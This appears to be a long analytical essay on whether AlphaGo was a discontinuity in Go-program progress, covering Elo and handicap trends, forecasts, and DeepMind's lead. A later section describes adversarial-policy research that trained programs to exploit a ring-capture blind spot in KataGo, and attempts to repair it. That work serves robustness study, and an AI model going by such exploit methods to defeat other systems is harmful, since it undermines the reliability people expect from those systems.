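The second reply is a good answer about the trend line. The first is less reassuring, because a stone in Christiano's sense and a handicap stone on the board differ greatly at the top of the game. For example, Christiano said that professional dans are "greatly compressed" compared with amateur ones, and Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, also notes that the top ratings seem closer together than the lower ones, though rating systems vary. Yudkowsky asked whether professional dans were compressed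 in Elo as well, or only in handicap stones. On the forum's figures, Fan Hui and Lee Sedol are 600 Elo points apart, or 2.6 amateur stones. That rating gap isn't small, though a small handicap might be enough to balance their games.

Handicap games suggest a much smaller jump than Elo does. According to *Computer Go*, MogoTW beat Catalin Taranu, a 5-dan professional, with a seven-stone handicap in 2010, and Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a 9-dan professional, with five stones in 2012. AlphaGo Lee needed none against Lee Sedol in March 2016. Going from five stones to none in four years is only one year ahead of a trend of one stone per year, or about two years ahead if the 4–1 score counts as another stone. The Elo table puts the same program five or six years ahead. The handicap estimate is rough because each handicap result came from a single game and the opponents differed, but noise probably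 isn't the main reason for the gap between the two estimates. On the Elo scale, Crazy Stone was about 1,670 points below the best human, which converts to more than seven amateur stones, whereas Zen had needed only five to beat a 9-dan professional.

Handicaps stop working as a measure of strength for programs much stronger than humans. seberle, in *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science*, quotes another player's view that converting these Elo differences into handicaps is "like converting apples to volts". The example was Leela Zero, a public program built on AlphaGo Zero's method. It beat the professional Haylee in even games and when giving a two-stone handicap, so convincingly that a human with those wins could have expected to win at three stones too. But at three stones Leela Zero played nonsense and lost easily, because training on even games hadn't prepared it for positions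 in which it was far behind.

Perfect play may also be only a few stones stronger than the best human play. seberle remembered reading, before AlphaGo, that some professionals thought the best players would need no more than about four stones to match a perfect player. If so, AlphaGo Zero can't be seven stones stronger than Lee Sedol, even though the Elo difference converts to about that many. Yudkowsky was less sure of the limit, and said he wouldn't have been shocked to learn that Lee Sedol could beat a perfect player if given nine stones. Still, he was very surprised by the claim that the final system was eight stones stronger than AlphaGo.

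Yudkowsky was right that one can choose a measure that makes AlphaGo look ordinary, and real handicap stones nearly do this for the match itself. But Elo has the better claim to be the measure people had settled on beforehand. Grace's most reliable data are KGS ranks, which KGS calculates from game results, much as an Elo system does. Extending her trend past 2013 therefore means extending it in rating points. When Christiano did that explicitly, his estimate roughly doubled. He had first tried a version that looked smoother, but he abandoned it after Yudkowsky questioned it.

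### Was progress gradual inside DeepMind?

Outsiders saw only four versions of AlphaGo. DeepMind must have had many more, and a graph of all of them might look much smoother. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, an entry in a personal wiki of notes on AI, asks whether Go strength jumped suddenly within DeepMind, how many designs the team tried before AlphaGo's, and how good the second-best one was. It adds that the answer wouldn't matter much to Hanson, who expects jumps in a narrow product anyway, but might matter to Christiano.

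DeepMind hasn't published a history of its attempts, but the two *Nature* papers contain parts of one. Four AlphaGo researchers had built the earlier network that won 11% of its games against Pachi without search, and described it at a conference in 2015. AlphaGo's self-play network raised that to 85%. If Pachi was equally strong in both tests, the difference is about 660 Elo points, which is more than three years of progress at the old pace, and DeepMind made it in perhaps a year. So the team was already making rapid progress before the Fan Hui match, in at least one visible step and probably several.

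The AlphaGo Zero paper also shows how much single design changes added. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of games. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with a residual network, a design that makes very deep networks easier to train, added over 600 points. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. Each gain equaled roughly three years of progress on the old trend. DeepMind took the residual design from research on image recognition. Both gains were large, though much smaller than the 3,255-point gap between Crazy Stone and AlphaGo Zero.

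Progress within a single training run was very smooth, with no jump visible from hour to hour. During AlphaGo Zero's training, a new network replaced the current best only after winning more than 55% of 400 test games, a margin of about 35 Elo points. The program went from random play to surpassing AlphaGo Lee in 36 hours through a long series of these steps.

This kind of smoothness doesn't remove the jump in the public record. Intermediate results can change how the rise is described, but not the size of the total gain. AlphaGo's rating rose by 595 points in the five months before the Lee Sedol match and by 1,119 in the ten months after it. Both rates are around 1,400 points a year, seven times the old pace, so DeepMind's progress from October 2015 to January 2017 looks like a steep and fairly straight line. AlphaGo Zero fell below that line, gaining 327 points in nine months. Christiano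 could call this a change of pace rather than a series of jumps, which fits his idea that a neglected field speeds up when serious investment arrives. But the distinction would make little difference to a rival company still improving at the old pace, which would fall ten years behind in two years.

### The ten-year mark

AI Impacts calls an advance a substantial discontinuity if it equals more than about ten years of past progress. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, it says such advances seem to be rare on measures people care about. At the time, it had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases.

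AI Impacts doesn't appear to have put AlphaGo through the same test. The page discusses AlphaZero because people had told the group that it was a discontinuity, at least in the ability to play several different games with one system. AI Impacts replied that it hadn't investigated the claim or looked especially closely for discontinuities elsewhere in AI. It also wondered whether anybody had been trying to improve that measure. People had been trying to improve strength at Go alone for decades, although the competitors were small. Of the 14 programs that Grace listed in 2013, individuals or pairs had developed nine, and university groups the other five.

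By the numbers above, AlphaGo Zero is a borderline case for the ten-year mark. It was 11.3 years ahead before any deductions, but it passes the mark only if the old pace was below about 217 points a year. Christiano's figure of 200 is below that, while Grace's stone a year, at 230, is above it. Subtracting two years for hardware puts AlphaGo Zero below the mark at either pace, unless one also moves the starting date from 2012 to 2015, which adds back about three years.

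AI Impacts also applies its ten-year threshold to single advances, and AlphaGo Zero's total combines four. No version in the table was more than five years ahead of where the earlier trend would have taken its predecessor. With the later starting date, AlphaGo Fan was slightly more than five years ahead, and AlphaGo Lee, which won in Seoul, was about eight years ahead when measured from Crazy Stone. The lead reaches ten years only if all four versions count as one invention that DeepMind released in stages. That is reasonable for Fan and Lee, which have nearly the same design. It is harder to defend for Master and Zero, which learned by a new method with a new kind of network and together account for half of the total lead over the earlier trend.

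## How surprised were forecasters, and what does surprise prove?

AlphaGo also has a reputation for arriving ten years earlier than people expected, which is a separate matter from the trend in playing strength. When DeepMind announced Fan Hui's defeat, Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* reported that many had expected computers to need at least another ten years to beat a champion. Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, told the magazine that the leap was "completely unexpected and unprecedented". But several people had gone on record before 2016 with predicted dates, which ranged from 2015 to 2040.

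### Guesses

The best-known guess came from Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone. For a May 2014 article, a *Wired* reporter asked him when a machine would win without a handicap. Coulom answered "maybe ten years" and added that he didn't like making predictions.

Brundage thought the supposed ten-year consensus partly reflected which experts people chose to quote. He knew of no rigorous attempt to survey them, and he and others had said publicly that Coulom was too pessimistic. In early 2015, he asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take. Bowling said five years at most.

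Feng-hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, had been just as optimistic much earlier. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he wrote that a machine could reach world-champion strength within ten years using the brute-force search that had worked in chess. Newer chips would make the machine 100 times faster than Deep Blue, running 480 of them in parallel would add another factor of 100, and ten more years of hardware progress would add a third factor of 100. That comes to a million times Deep Blue's speed, or over 100 trillion positions per second. To get from speed to playing strength, Hsu had to assume that top Go players calculate about as deeply as top chess players, so his forecast, though unusually detailed, was still a guess.

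*Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, a blogger's reply to Hsu, argued that Monte Carlo search was the more promising method. AlphaGo arrived within the ten years Hsu had predicted, but it used the Monte Carlo search that the blogger had favored.

Hsu and Bowling both gave deadlines, and a forecast that something will happen by a deadline is more likely to come true than one that names a specific date. Go players made similar guesses. In June 2011, a member of the forum Life in 19x19 wrote in the thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS* that better-than-human play was "maybe 10 years" away. The following year, Althofer asked other members in *Provocative Question* when programs would overtake professionals, and one thought it would take at least five years or so.

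Go players were sometimes too optimistic about computer Go. When Zen reached 6 dan on the KGS Go server in March 2012, *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012) included a poll on when a program would hold 7 dan consistently. Of the 27 voters, 22 expected it within two years. Almost four years later, an experimental Zen had reached 7 dan only briefly.

### Two extrapolations, nine years apart

An extrapolation needs an estimate of how far programs still have to go and how fast they are getting there:

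$$\text{years remaining} = \frac{\text{gap in stones}}{\text{stones gained per year}}.$$

Hearn's *How long until a computer beats a pro* gives the simplest version of the calculation. In August 2008, the program MoGo beat Myungwan Kim, an 8-dan professional, with a nine-stone handicap. One of MoGo's programmers said that doubling its computing power let it win 63% of games against the original version, which Hearn counted as half a stone. A full stone would then take four times the power, or about four years of hardware progress. Kim thought a game at eight stones would be hard, so Hearn set the gap at eight stones and estimated that closing it would take 32 years. He found this surprisingly long and thought better algorithms might shorten it by a decade. His estimate assumed a gain of a quarter of a stone a year, far below the historical pace, because it included only hardware progress.

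Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extended the trend as it stood in 2011 and expected superhuman Go in 2015. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that programs had recently been improving by about one dan a year and that, at this rate, they might beat the world champion in about a decade, or around 2024.

Bostrom's two numbers imply a gap of ten dan. Brundage reports Yamashita's date but not the pace or the gap behind it, so both have to be inferred from what people could see in 2011. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) lists Zen's KGS rank as 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010 and 4 dan in 2011, an average gain of 1.5 dan a year. *Computers reach 5d on KGS* (2011) reports that Zen rose from 3 dan in August 2010 to 5 dan by the following June, or 2.4 dan a year. A four-year forecast implies a gap of 6 dan at the first pace and 9.6 dan at the second.

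| Forecast | Stones gained per year | Gap in stones | Years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hearn, from the 2008 match | 0.25 | 8 | 32 |
| Yamashita, if he used the 2009–11 pace | 1.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Yamashita, if he used the 2010–11 pace | 2.4 | 9.6 | 4 |
| Bostrom, 2014 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

If Yamashita used the faster pace, he and Bostrom assumed nearly the same gap and disagreed almost entirely about pace. If he used the slower one, the gap accounted for slightly more of their disagreement than the pace did. Either way, Bostrom's gap looks too large. It was larger than Yamashita's, but it should have been smaller because programs had improved between 2011 and 2014.

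Zen had beaten the 9-dan professional Takemiya Masaki with a four-stone handicap in 2012. By DeepMind's later ratings, Crazy Stone was about seven stones weaker than the best human. At the rate of improvement Bostrom used, a gap of four to seven stones would have closed between 2018 and 2021, so his forecast could have been several years closer to the actual date without his knowing anything about DeepMind.

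Yamashita's forecast was within a year of the correct date, but the trend he extended had stopped by the time AlphaGo won. Zen was at 6 dan in March 2012, and the best commercial programs were still at that level in 2015. Brundage notes that Yamashita would probably have revised his forecast if he had repeated it around the start of 2015. AlphaGo then made up the missing progress in one step. Its victory came a year later than a 2011 forecast predicted and about eight years earlier than one from 2014, so how surprising it looks depends on which few years of progress the forecaster extended.

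### The forecasting sites

When DeepMind announced the Fan Hui result, Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities for future events, had an open question on whether a program would beat a professional at Go. The blogger Scott Alexander says in Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) that the forecast rose from 30% before the match to 90% afterwards. He attributes the remaining 10% to doubts over whether the match was official enough to count.

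How to interpret these figures depends on the question's wording and dates. Metaculus' *AI beats professional Go players* (2015) asked whether an AI player would beat "a professionally ranked human" in 2016. It opened on 22 December 2015, more than ten weeks after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui in private, so the 30% came before the announcement but after the match. That win also couldn't settle the question, because it happened in October 2015. After the announcement, the 131 forecasters were mainly estimating whether AlphaGo would beat a professional again, with a match against Lee Sedol already scheduled.

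The crowd favoured AlphaGo in that match. On 8 March, the day before the first game, AlphaGo's forecast chance of winning was 64% on Metaculus and 65% on Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site. Both numbers had been fairly stable for weeks. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) shows a final forecast of 98% from 571 people, but that question stayed open until 12 March, when AlphaGo was already 2–0 up.

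Experts had also revised their expectations. On the day of the announcement, the computer scientist Bart Selman told the Future of Life Institute that superhuman Go now seemed quite likely to be within reach (*Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, 2016). But Lee Sedol said he was confident of winning.

A 65% chance of winning a five-game match implies that the players are nearly equal. If AlphaGo's chance were the same in every game, it would need to be only 58%, which corresponds to a lead of under 60 Elo points. DeepMind's later ratings put AlphaGo about 140 points above the best human, which gives it a 69% chance per game and 82% for the match, so the crowd underestimated it, but not by much.

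After the second game, forecasters erred in the other direction. Metaculus' question *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* stood at 25%, which implies that AlphaGo had about a 91% chance of winning each game. Lee won the fourth game. Over two games, forecasters had gone from thinking the players were nearly equal to thinking Lee would probably lose every remaining game.

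### Did superforecasters say 20%?

In his 2021 discussions with Christiano, Yudkowsky remembered these forecasts differently. He said that superforecasters (people the Good Judgment organisation has singled out for their accuracy) had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol, and that he hadn't disagreed at the time. He used this as an example of good forecasters failing to predict a jump.

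Matthew Barnett, who works on AI forecasting, replied with the 65% and 64% figures and called the statement false. He argued that if the forecasters had been right and Yudkowsky wrong, people should trust forecasters slightly more and Yudkowsky slightly less. He thought this mattered because much of Yudkowsky's argument seemed to depend on AlphaGo having been surprising.

Yudkowsky answered that he had bet his own money and advised others on their bets, so he would be surprised if his memory were that bad. He added that anyone can post on either site, whereas he remembered superforecasters giving a figure of around 20%. He linked to one forecaster's comment on Good Judgment Open as an example, but admitted that his memory of reading it might be false. Barnett accepted that Yudkowsky might have meant a smaller group. He said a fair number of Metaculus users had chosen 20%, but over 80% of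 the site's users had gone higher.

The public records show what the crowds thought, but not what superforecasters thought. If the 65% was a simple average of all 571 forecasters on Good Judgment Open, it could have included 57 superforecasters who said 20%, with everyone else averaging 70%. Checking Yudkowsky's claim would require the individual forecasts from before 9 March and a list of who was a superforecaster, not just one comment.

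Another participant in the exchange suggested that the exact timing didn't matter, because forecasters had still updated a lot when they heard about Fan Hui's loss. This supports part of Yudkowsky's point, since the crowd was clearly surprised in January. But the January question was whether any professional would lose in 2016, while the March one was whether a particular program could beat Lee Sedol. A forecaster who gave AlphaGo 20% in March may only have doubted that it had improved enough in five months. That doubt would be weak evidence about whether the program that beat Fan Hui had broken the earlier trend.

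### Where the surprise came from

An advance can surprise people because progress broke from its trend. It can also surprise them because they had misjudged the trend, because the developer kept quiet about its work, or because someone spent far more than they expected. All of these happened in Go, but they explain different surprises.

Coulom's guess of 2024 gives a rough estimate of how much of the surprise came from a break in the trend and how much from his misjudgement. If Crazy Stone in May 2014 was as strong as the version DeepMind tested in 2015, and programs had gained one stone a year from that May, they would have reached Fan Hui's level in early 2019. AlphaGo got there in October 2015, a bit over three years before the trend date, and Coulom's guess was more than five years after the trend date, so most of the surprise would come from his pessimism. But Coulom may have meant the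 very best professionals. The trend reaches Lee Sedol's level in mid-2021. AlphaGo beat him more than five years before that date, and Coulom's guess was less than three years after it, so about two thirds of the surprise would reflect a real break.

Coulom knew the field as well as anyone, and by 2014 programs had barely improved on KGS for two years. At half a stone a year, a five-stone gap takes ten years to close. If he reasoned this way, his mistake was to assume that the slowdown would continue.

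Secrecy about Fan Hui's loss explains much of the surprise on Metaculus. Anyone who knew about the loss in December would have put the chance of a win in 2016 far above 30%. But secrecy explains little of the surprise measured in years, because the result was hidden for less than four months and seemed to come ten years early.

Go players had seen an early sign of AlphaGo in DeepMind's published research. Uberdude (2016), a member of the forum Life in 19x19, recalled that players there had discussed a paper by DeepMind researchers around the end of 2014. Its network predicted human moves with 55% accuracy, but players had no good way to turn that figure into a rank, and some doubted that it meant much for playing strength. Looking back, Uberdude guessed that the network combined with tree search might have been about 3 dan at the time, and that the value network had supplied much of the later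 improvement.

Spending was harder to foresee. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* mentions an event in November 2014 at which programs ran on two-core laptops. Eleven months later, AlphaGo played Fan Hui on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier results was also assuming, perhaps without noticing, that Go programs would still come from small teams with ordinary computers. Brundage wanted regular forecasts that gave a range of outcomes for different levels of effort, data and hardware.

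One of Brundage's own forecasts shows how much computing resources matter when judging a trend forecast. At the start of 2017, he extended the trend in AI performance on Atari games and gave an 80% chance that the best median score would end the year between 300% and 500% of a human tester's. Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, counts this as correct because a system called Ape-X reached 434%, but Ape-X used a great deal of computing power. The best comparable system he knew of with resources similar to those of 2016 reached only 223%, so the forecast would have been wrong had resources stayed constant. In Go, by contrast, unexpected spending made a trend forecast too slow.

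### A low probability for one year

Even without the secrecy, a 30% forecast for 2016 would be weak evidence of a discontinuity. If an event has the same 30% chance every year, the median wait is

$$\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1 - 0.3)} \approx 1.9 \text{ years}.$$

Someone who thought a win over a professional was ten years away in this sense should have given a win in 2016 only about a 7% chance. So the Metaculus crowd in December 2015 was much closer to expecting a win within a couple of years than in the mid-2020s.

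Low probabilities for single years also arise when progress is smooth. A forecaster might be sure that programs are improving steadily but unsure how strong they are, and so give each year from 2016 to 2020 a 20% chance of being the one when they pass the professionals. Whichever of those years the victory comes in, the forecaster will have thought it unlikely, even though there was no discontinuity.

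A low probability for AlphaGo's victory supports the idea of jumps only if people who believed in jumps would have given a higher one. Most of them can't say when a jump will come, and Yudkowsky himself bet against AlphaGo. A forecast can reveal a discontinuity only if it gives the expected strength of programs by a given date, with a margin of error, and the result falls well outside that margin.

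Yes-or-no questions also make steady progress look abrupt. *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go* (2012) describes a $1,000 bet on whether a program could beat Tromp, an amateur of about 1 dan. Tromp beat the program The Many Faces of Go 4–0 in 2010, which seemed to settle the matter, but he lost 3–1 to Zen in January 2012. The result changed partly because Zen was a stronger program to begin with, already at 3 dan on KGS in 2010. The rest of the difference came from Zen's improvement of one or two dan a year, which was enough to reverse the result.

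## How quickly did Go programs pass through the range of human skill?

In his March 2016 post, Yudkowsky also argued that any close contest between people and programs was bound to be brief. He called human-equivalent competence a "small and undistinguished region" of what is possible, so an AI is nearly always far below or far above human level. He thought the time an AI spends near that level gets shorter as AI advances and as more computing power accumulates for new methods to use. He said Go programs had been roughly as good as the best humans for "a week in late January".

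Yudkowsky reasoned that because DeepMind had fixed the date of the Seoul match in advance, instead of waiting until AlphaGo was barely good enough, the program was unlikely to be exactly level with Lee Sedol. While the first game was still in doubt, he tweeted that a 3–2 result for either player would surprise him most. The 4–1 score fits his prediction but is weak evidence for it, because two equal players would produce a score of 4–1 or 5–0 in 37.5% of five-game matches.

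### One week or fourteen

By DeepMind's ratings, AlphaGo gained 595 Elo points in the five months between the Fan Hui and Lee Sedol matches. If it improved steadily, it passed the best human's level at the end of January 2016, which fits Yudkowsky's date well.

AlphaGo was gaining about 27 rating points a week. A player with a 27-point lead wins only 54% of games, too small a difference to show up in an ordinary match. If two players count as roughly equal when each wins at least a quarter of their games, they can be up to 191 points apart in either direction. AlphaGo took about 14 weeks to cross that 382-point range, from mid-December to late March, and the match in Seoul fell within that period. Based on the same ratings, a 3–2 score, the result that would have surprised Yudkowsky most, had a 46% chance.

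### Thirty years from beginner to champion

AI Impacts' estimate of the time from beginner to superhuman play is more than a thousand times longer, at over 30 years. Grace starts with the first Go program, which Albert Zobrist wrote in 1968. Programs seem to have been better than human beginners by 1987, though the evidence is mostly informed guesses. She dates superhuman play to 2017.

Grace chose 2017 because beating Ke Jie that May didn't prove that AlphaGo was the better player overall. But AlphaGo Zero beat the May version by 89 games to 11. If the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, AlphaGo Zero should win more than half of its games against him.

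Yudkowsky and Grace can both be roughly right, because he measured how long Go programs took to pass the very best players, while she measured the whole climb from beginner level. The table uses dates from the match and server records to show the time from several starting points to two endpoints.

| Starting point | When programs reached it | Time to the win over Lee Sedol, March 2016 | Time to the 60–0 online record, January 2017 |
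|---|---|---:|---:|
| Beginner | before 1987 | over 29 years | over 30 years |
| Amateur 1 dan | 2009 | about 7 years | about 8 years |
| Strong amateur, 6 dan | March 2012 | 4 years | 4 years 10 months |
| Ordinary professional (Fan Hui) | by October 2015 | 5 months | 15 months |
| Champion (Lee Sedol) | by March 2016 | – | 10 months |

The last two starting dates are the latest possible ones, since a program may already be much stronger than a player when it first beats him. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0 in their formal games, so it had probably reached his level some time before.

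Yudkowsky also claims that the human range is narrow compared with what lies below and above it, and Go counts against this. Programs took at most 19 years to get from the first attempt to beginner level, then more than 30 to get from there to the top. The human range also looks wide when measured in handicap stones. Amateur grades run from 30 kyu up to 7 dan, which is 36 steps of about one stone each, and the best professionals are a few stones above that. There may be little room above them, if perfect play is only about four stones stronger. In 2026 Shin Jin-seo, a leading South Korean professional, reportedly won two games out of three with a two-stone handicap against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

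Yudkowsky could answer that Go has a ceiling and general intelligence may not, but then Go can't show that the range of human intelligence is small either.

### What the later matches add

AlphaGo's results became more lopsided after Seoul. The 60 online wins of early 2017 are the best evidence of its strength, because they imply a lead of at least 500 Elo points over the professionals who played. The 3–0 win over Ke Jie is much weaker evidence. An equal opponent would lose all three games one time in eight, and at the usual 5% level the score rules out only that AlphaGo's chance of winning each game was below about 37%.

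AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, which implies a lead of at least 600 Elo points. But that lead is over another program, and it may not hold against other opponents. Later research on KataGo found extreme cases in which such a lead did not hold.

### Game 4

AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game in Seoul was the first sign that a program could be stronger than the best humans and still have odd weaknesses. Lee Sedol had lost the first three games when he played move 78, a wedge between AlphaGo's stones in the centre of the board. Hassabis wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo made its mistake on move 79, when its value network still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. The estimate collapsed only around move 87. AlphaGo then played several moves that commentators could see were bad, and eventually resigned.

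DeepMind's researchers later said that the policy network had given move 78, Lee's wedge, a probability of about 1 in 10,000. This may have mattered because AlphaGo's search formula gives likelier moves a larger bonus, which shrinks with each visit. The search must visit a move with a probability of 0.4 about 4,000 times before its bonus falls to that of an untried move with a probability of 0.0001. So the search probably considered the wedge late and explored it little. AlphaGo's bad moves afterwards are typical of programs that maximise their chance of winning. Once every sound move loses, the search may prefer a poor one that works only if the opponent blunders.

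AlphaGo's loss in game 4 was awkward for Yudkowsky, who had just compared people who thought they could spot its mistakes to people who thought they could see exploitable patterns in stock prices. He had argued that if a human prefers move X and the program plays Y, the human should conclude that X was worse than it looked or Y was better. After the game, he called AlphaGo "superhuman with bugs" and said it played some moves that only looked stupid and a few that really were.

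He also said the "Kasparov Window" might be wider than he had thought. This was his name for play that is partly superhuman but still flawed enough for a human to understand, exploit and sometimes defeat. He thought chess programs had left this window years earlier, and he expected to know within a few years what Go looked like without the bugs.

### A losing strategy that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) searched systematically for bugs in the Go program KataGo by training another program solely to beat it. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It learns by self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero did, and they estimate that it is superhuman when its search makes more than 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, they put it more than 600 Elo points above the top-ranked human.

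The attacking program, or "adversary", plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own turns. It can run KataGo's network on any position but can't see the network's weights. Tree search normally models the opponent as a copy of the program itself. The researchers changed the adversary's search to predict KataGo's replies with KataGo's policy network. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary started winning.

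The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early and end the game while behind. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a second adversary, which exploited a much more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

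This adversary won 97% of its games when KataGo made 4,096 visits per move. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo made 10 million visits per move, which takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The researchers also let KataGo make a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, and it chose a losing move every time. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

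A 97% win rate puts the adversary about 600 Elo points above KataGo. Yet human amateurs easily beat the adversary, because it plays Go badly apart from this one trick. No set of ratings can describe all these results, since amateurs beat the adversary, which beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who beat amateurs.

Humans can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned it from the adversary's game records. Without computer help, he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot on the KGS server. He also beat it after giving it nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a professional would practically never lose to anyone. Pelrine beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits, and other players have since beaten several more programs in the same way.

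Nobody has published such a test on the AlphaGo versions that played in 2016 and 2017. The nearest evidence is an attack by Timbers and colleagues that won 65% of games against a replica of AlphaZero making 800 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that the replica's strength at that setting was somewhere between that of a top-300 human and slightly superhuman.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

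A person who has seen the ring can easily defend against it, but KataGo learned only a partial defense from months of training. In December 2022, its developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions of this kind. By May 2023 the original adversary had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

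In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two of their own. In one, they alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows how often an adversary trained against each program beat it with a ring attack.

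| Program under attack | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---:|---:|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 97% | – |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| Transformer program | – | 78% |

The rising figures for KataGo show that more than a year of training on ring positions hadn't removed the weakness. They don't mean that its defence got worse, because the researchers used a different attacker each time. Another adversary used an unrelated trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones pointlessly, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

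Wu had suggested that the network can't detect when information passed around the ring has returned to its starting point, so it counts the same empty neighbouring points several times and rates the ring as safe. The transformer's failure suggests that convolution isn't the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only opponents of equal strength has little incentive to explore unusual positions.

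A network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers has done better on a limited test. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024), alternating the two kinds of layer reduced the attack's estimated success from 70% to 24% on 24 games that Wang and colleagues had supplied. But these were old games, and KataGo's history shows that defending against a known attack is easier than defending against a new one. A new adversary trained against the mixed network would be a fairer test.

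Defences have made the trick harder for people. Tseng and colleagues report that a human expert could repeat several of the newer attacks. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes a game from March 2024 in which Pelrine beats the December 2023 KataGo, but KataGo was playing without search. According to the site, the technique is difficult to learn and requires more precision as KataGo searches more.

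### Superhuman on average

Despite these results, the 2016 and 2017 matches are still evidence of the programs' strength in ordinary play. Lee Sedol and the online professionals were trying to play good Go, and the programs are far better than people against that kind of play. The word "superhuman" is misleading if it suggests that a program is better in every position.

Tseng and colleagues offer a stricter standard, which they call "human-robust". A program fails if an all-knowing observer, able to hand some of its decisions to a person of ordinary skill, could find any point where that person, without hindsight, would reliably and deliberately do much better. All the Go programs they tested fail, because an amateur could avoid the losing blunders virtually every time.

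By this standard, Go programs were still inside Yudkowsky's Kasparov window in May 2024, the date of the newest KataGo network in the study. That was more than eight years after game 4, and he had expected programs to cross the window quickly. His inference from apparent mistakes is also weaker, because an amateur who says that KataGo should save its ring is right.

### A steady trend can cross the top quickly

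On the ordinary-play measure, programs passed the best humans quickly, but this does not by itself show a discontinuity, because a steady trend would also cross such a narrow range quickly. Fan Hui and Lee Sedol were only about 600 Elo points apart. At the old pace of 200 points a year, programs would have needed three years to get from Fan Hui's level to Lee Sedol's, about a tenth of the time they took to climb from beginner to champion.

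DeepMind's pace of roughly 1,400 points a year cut those three years to about five months. Only this second reduction, a factor of seven, is evidence of a break from the earlier trend. DeepMind's scaling study showed that extra chips alone could produce much of such a gain.

A program improving by 200 points a year takes just under two years to go from winning a quarter of its games against the champion to winning three quarters. People who follow Go only through famous matches could easily miss most of that period. AlphaGo lost one game to Lee Sedol, and by DeepMind's ratings it should have lost about three in ten. If programs had leapt over the human level, no version would have been so closely matched with the champion.

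Grace's estimate of thirty years can't rule out a discontinuity either. On the old trend, programs would have reached Lee Sedol's level in about 2021, so progress from beginner level to his level would have taken over 34 years instead of over 29. Nobody knows precisely enough when programs reached beginner level to detect a five-year jump from the total.

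## How long did DeepMind's lead last?

A project can gain a decisive strategic advantage only if its lead lasts long enough to use, so Yudkowsky's point about local gains depends partly on how soon others caught up. AlphaGo never played an official match against the programs that followed it. Synced (2017), a technology news site, reports that DeepMind declined an invitation to that year's UEC Cup, a computer Go tournament in Tokyo. DeepMind then retired AlphaGo after the Ke Jie match in May 2017. Anyone estimating its lead therefore has to compare AlphaGo's results against human players with those of its rivals.

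### Catching up with the 2016 AlphaGo

The Chinese internet company Tencent began considering its own Go program, later called Fine Art, on 28 January 2016, the day *Nature* published the AlphaGo paper. A Tencent vice president messaged an engineer named Liu Yongsheng that day to ask if he felt confident about building one. Liu knew little about the subject and spent the Chinese New Year holiday reading about it. His first demo, on 4 March, played at about 5 kyu, the level of an intermediate amateur.

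Tencent then put together a team of 13, and by the end of June Fine Art had passed amateur 6 dan. It first beat a professional on 23 August. In November it won five of six games against Park Junghwan, South Korea's top player, and one of two against Ke Jie. From mid-February 2017 it was winning about 90% of its games against national and world champions.

By DeepMind's ratings, AlphaGo Lee was about 140 Elo points above the best human. Fine Art's 5–1 score against Park isn't enough to show that it was as strong, because one of two equal players would do at least that well over six games about one time in five. Its 90% win rate is better evidence, since it implies a lead of about 380 points. The games were online, and online games are often fast, which favours programs, but 380 points is far enough above 140 to allow for a large error. Fine Art therefore probably reached AlphaGo Lee's level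 between November 2016 and February 2017, 8 to 11 months after the match in Seoul. According to a timeline in the forum thread *Games from 10th UEC Cup*, Ke Jie had lost 13 games in a row to Fine Art by March 2017, two months before his official match against AlphaGo.

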